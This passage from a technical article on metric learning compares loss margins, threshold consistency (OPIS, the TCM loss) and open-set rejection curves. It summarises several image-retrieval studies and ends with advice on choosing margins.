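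OPIS can miss a difference in the thresholds that classes need when it is computed at a single threshold. A class with 98% of matches accepted and 60% of non-matches rejected has the same utility as a class with those rates swapped, although the first needs a stricter threshold and the second a looser one. Averaging over a range of thresholds reduces this problem, because tightening the threshold helps the first class and hurts the second.

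Zhang and colleagues plotted OPIS against recall at 1 for models with different losses, networks and batch sizes. Higher recall went with more consistent thresholds among the less accurate models, but with less consistent thresholds among the most accurate ones. For example, three networks trained with the same search loss on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, had recalls of 70.7%, 80.9% and 83.9%, and OPIS values of 0.28, 0.21 and 0.37 thousandths. The models differ in several ways, so the plot does not show that accuracy itself makes thresholds inconsistent.

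### Separate margins for matching and non-matching pairs

The study's remedy, the Threshold-Consistent Margin (TCM) loss, is an addition to an ordinary search loss. It has one cosine margin for matching pairs of images, *m*<sup>+</sup>, and another for non-matching pairs, *m*<sup>−</sup>. Let *H*<sup>+</sup> be the matching pairs in the batch that score at or below *m*<sup>+</sup>, and *H*<sup>−</sup> the non-matching pairs that score at or above *m*<sup>−</sup>. With equal weights, the loss is

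$$L_{\text{TCM}} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{s \in H^+} (m^+ - s) + \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{s \in H^-} (s - m^-)$$

Pairs that meet their margin have no effect. The total pull stays the same however many pairs violate the margin, so each violating pair gets a larger share of it as training leaves fewer of them.

For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the study recommends margins of about 0.9 and 0.5. The 0.5 margin is easy to meet because it only requires images of different classes to lie at least 60° apart, which is possible for thousands of classes in 512 dimensions. Proxy-Anchor's usual target of −0.1 is much harder to reach.

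The table shows some of the results. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same classes in their main experiments on birds (CUB) and cars. They repeated both experiments with unseen classes in an appendix.

| Test | Test classes | OPIS × 1,000, without and with TCM | Recall at 1, without and with TCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Unseen | 0.37, 0.17 | 83.9%, 84.8% |
| Online products | Unseen | 0.17, 0.06 | 79.8%, 82.7% |
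| Birds | Familiar | 0.44, 0.10 | 87.7%, 87.6% |
| Birds | Unseen | 1.68, 0.92 | 86.5%, 86.5% |
| Cars | Familiar | 0.47, 0.45 | 89.9%, 89.7% |
| Cars | Unseen | 0.77, 0.63 | 89.5%, 90.2% |

In the study's plots of individual classes, OPIS fell by up to 55%. Across all 16 combinations of dataset, network and search loss in the main results, it fell by 4% to 77%, while changes in recall at 1 ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.9. The losses in recall are no larger than the differences random initialisation can cause.

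Because OPIS averages squared differences, its percentage drops overstate the practical change. On iNaturalist, a species' utility typically differed from the average by 1.9 percentage points without TCM and by 1.3 with it. The gap between the best and worst tenth of species narrowed more, from about 9 points to 4.5. Even with TCM, thresholds were far less consistent for unseen birds than for familiar ones. TCM helped less with networks pretrained by CLIP or by two other methods that use much larger image collections, lowering OPIS by only 6% to 11%.

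The size of the margins mattered mostly for non-matching pairs. In a sweep on iNaturalist with a different search loss, every combination of margins made thresholds more consistent. But when the margin for non-matching pairs was as strict as 0.25, recall fell below the 67.4% reached without TCM. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such a strict margin interferes with the main loss.

### Which parts of the loss help

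Zhang and colleagues also added other losses to the same search loss in place of TCM.

| Added loss | Recall at 1 | OPIS × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 0.33 |
| ArcFace | 62.3% | 0.36 |
| Triplet | 66.2% | 0.35 |
| Contrastive | 67.1% | 0.10 |
| TCM | 69.1% | 0.17 |

Adding ArcFace lowered recall by five points and made thresholds slightly less consistent. ArcFace compares each image with class vectors and applies its margin to every image, whereas TCM compares images with each other and ignores pairs that already meet their margins. Of the four added losses, only the two that improved consistency, contrastive loss and TCM, have absolute margins. This fits the earlier argument for a fixed point, although the four losses also differ in other ways.

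The study also tested TCM with parts removed. These figures come from a more accurate network on iNaturalist, measured when each version reached its best recall in training.

| Version | Recall at 1 | OPIS × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No TCM | 83.9% | 0.37 |
| Full TCM | 84.8% | 0.17 |
| Matching pairs only | 79.0% | 0.06 |
| Non-matching pairs only | 72.5% | 0.14 |
| Both terms, applied to all pairs | 78.1% | 0.31 |

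Using only the term that pulls matching pairs together gave the most consistent thresholds but lowered recall by five points, so a low OPIS alone doesn't show that a model is good. Applying both terms to all pairs, including those that already met their margins, lowered recall by six points and barely improved consistency. This is the study's most direct evidence that training on easy examples can hurt ranking.

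A similar loss called ROADMAP also ignores easy pairs, but it divides by the number of all pairs, not just those that violate the margin. Nearly all non-matching pairs in a large batch are easy, so the few difficult ones contribute little to the loss. ROADMAP lowered recall from 83.9% to 79.4%, while OPIS fell from 0.37 to 0.24 thousandths. So how a loss averages over examples can matter as much as where it puts the margin.

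### A sweep in which larger margins helped

Kim and colleagues tested Proxy-Anchor on photographs of cars, with margins from 0 to 0.4 and scales *α* from 4 to 64. Recall at 1 rose with the margin, though only a little when *α* was large. The usual margin of 0.1 was not the best setting, because they had not tuned it on the test data.

Recall was still rising at a margin of 0.4, even though with 98 training classes no arrangement of embeddings and proxies can meet a margin above about 0.34. An unreachable target therefore need not harm a ranking. This does not show that larger margins are harmless to accuracy on familiar classes, because the network trained on 98 car models and the test used 98 others, and the search did not use the proxies to which the margin applies.

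### Tighter classes and new classes

Other studies found that separating the training classes more strongly can make a network less useful for new ones. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation by comparing the average cosine distance within classes to the average distance overall:

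$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings for eight other sets of photographs. The table shows results for four of the losses on two of those sets.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | CIFAR-10 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.35 | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
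| Softmax on cosines | 77.9% | 0.64 | 89.9% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 82.2% | 15.3% |

Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new datasets was −0.93. Changing only the temperature of the cosine loss produced the same pattern. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy on cars from 62.9% to 38.6%. At 0.08, ImageNet accuracy was still 77.6%, but accuracy on cars fell to 25.7%. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that strongly separated features fit the training classes too closely. When they retrained the whole network on the new photographs, the choice of loss made little difference.

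They did not test explicit margins, and telling two new classes apart is a different task from rejecting both. A network could confuse two unfamiliar cars and still place each far from every known class. But if training erases the details that distinguish a new car from a known one, the network also becomes worse at rejecting the new car.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Negative Margin Matters*, varied the relative margin in a softmax loss. On a small version of ImageNet, a larger margin raised accuracy on the training classes and lowered it on new classes with only one or five labelled examples each. A slightly negative margin, which lets the positive score fall a little below the negative ones, worked best for the new classes. In a smaller experiment, they trained on seven of the ten handwritten digits and checked where images of the other three fell. With a large margin, images of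 one new digit fell inside the clusters of several known digits, where they would get high scores and a threshold would probably accept them.

In contrast, Kim and colleagues found that larger margins improved search among new classes. The difference may come from the type of margin or from the data. New car models differ from one another in much the same ways as those in the training set, and the Proxy-Anchor network had already learned general features from ImageNet.

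### A smaller margin that improved rejection

Lu, D'Ascenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Class Separation is Not What You Need*, studied rejection directly. Their network looks at two images and gives one score, *s*, which should be positive if both show the same class. With *l* = 1 for matching pairs and *l* = −1 for all others, the loss has an absolute margin *δ* on both sides of zero:

$$L = \max(0,\ \delta - l\,s)$$

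With no training beyond ImageNet, the network compared each test image with the average embedding of each known class. AUROC generally improved as the margin shrank, until the network became worse at telling classes apart. With *δ* = 0.01, AUROC averaged 0.711 on four tests, against 0.699 for an earlier loss based on squared errors. When the known examples and the test images differed in style, such as photographs and sketches, the smaller margin gave no advantage over the earlier loss (0.641 against 0.649).

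Part of the gain may come from the scoring rule. The scores have no fixed scale, so a network can meet a small margin by giving small scores. The detector applies softmax to the scores and uses the largest resulting value. When all scores are near zero, that value closely follows the top score's lead over the average, but when scores are large, it can be close to one for many inputs. Lu and colleagues do not report accuracy on the known classes, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy was lost, if any, in improving rejection.

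*Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) comes closer to measuring both effects. It concerns systems that choose which unlabelled images people should label next, where images of unknown classes waste labelling effort. Its detector has separate bounds on the energy of known and unknown images and learns from examples of both. On CIFAR-100, a loose bound of −10 for known images quickly reduced the final accuracy because too many unknown images passed the detector. A strict bound of −40 reduced it only gradually. Erring on the strict side did less harm in this setting, but the final accuracy combines the effects of accepting unknown images and rejecting known ones.

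### One curve for both effects

A change of loss can improve both ranking and score levels, as binary cross-entropy did on ImageNet, or make both accuracy and rejection worse, as the triplet loss did on ImageNet-200. The choice is harder when one improves and the other gets worse. A curve that *GHOST* credits to Dhamija and colleagues displays both. Van den Bergh and colleagues define its two axes for a threshold *θ* as

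$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs with the right class first and a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

CCR stands for correct classification rate, and FPR is the false acceptance rate. For the two network states in the earlier example, the best CCR at each FPR is as follows.

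| State | FPR 0% | FPR 50% | FPR 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, small margin | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Q, large margin | 67% | 67% | 67% |

At the right end of the curve the system accepts everything, so the value there is ordinary accuracy. P has the higher accuracy, 100% to 67%, and Q has the higher AUROC, 1 to 0.5. The curves cross, so the better state depends on how many unseen recordings the system may accept. The area under the curve, which papers often report as a single figure, is 0.50 for P and 0.67 for Q, but it includes false acceptance rates that no user would tolerate.

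Outlier exposure and Objectosphere showed this conflict on the hardest ImageNet test of van den Bergh and colleagues. Both methods kept high AUROCs, so looking only at AUROC would have missed the damage to similar known classes.

### Choosing a margin

To choose a margin, a developer can train several networks at each setting and plot their curves on validation data that includes some unseen classes. If the system may accept at most 1% of unseen inputs, the best margin is the one with the highest average CCR at that acceptance rate. If the differences between margins are no larger than those between random seeds, the data do not show which margin is better. The developer then fixes the threshold and measures both rates again on other unseen classes. This takes a fair amount of data, since 1% of 200 unseen recordings is only two.

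Some systems must meet a minimum accuracy instead of a maximum false acceptance rate. *GHOST* therefore also proposes finding the lowest FPR that keeps accuracy at a set level. If a system had to classify every known recording in the example correctly, P would accept half of the unseen recordings and Q could not meet the requirement.

An average CCR can hide a swap between two similar classes, so it helps to also compute the rate for each class. *GHOST* reports the standard deviation of these rates divided by their mean. At a threshold of 0.4, this ratio is 0 for P, where every class has a rate of 100%, and 0.71 for Q, where A and C have rates of 100% and B has a rate of zero.

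A margin that works best on one test may not do so on another. *AlignedHPO* (2026) describes a method for automatically tuning the parameters of the ArcFace loss. Of the tuned versions, the one tuned on a given face benchmark did best on that benchmark. Yet ArcFace with its original settings was more accurate than the tuned versions on two of the three benchmarks, including one used for tuning. The tuning maximised an approximation of AUROC, whereas the tests measured accuracy, which may explain part of the gap. A developer who cares about false acceptances at a fixed threshold should therefore tune the margin on that measure, using unseen inputs like those the system will receive.
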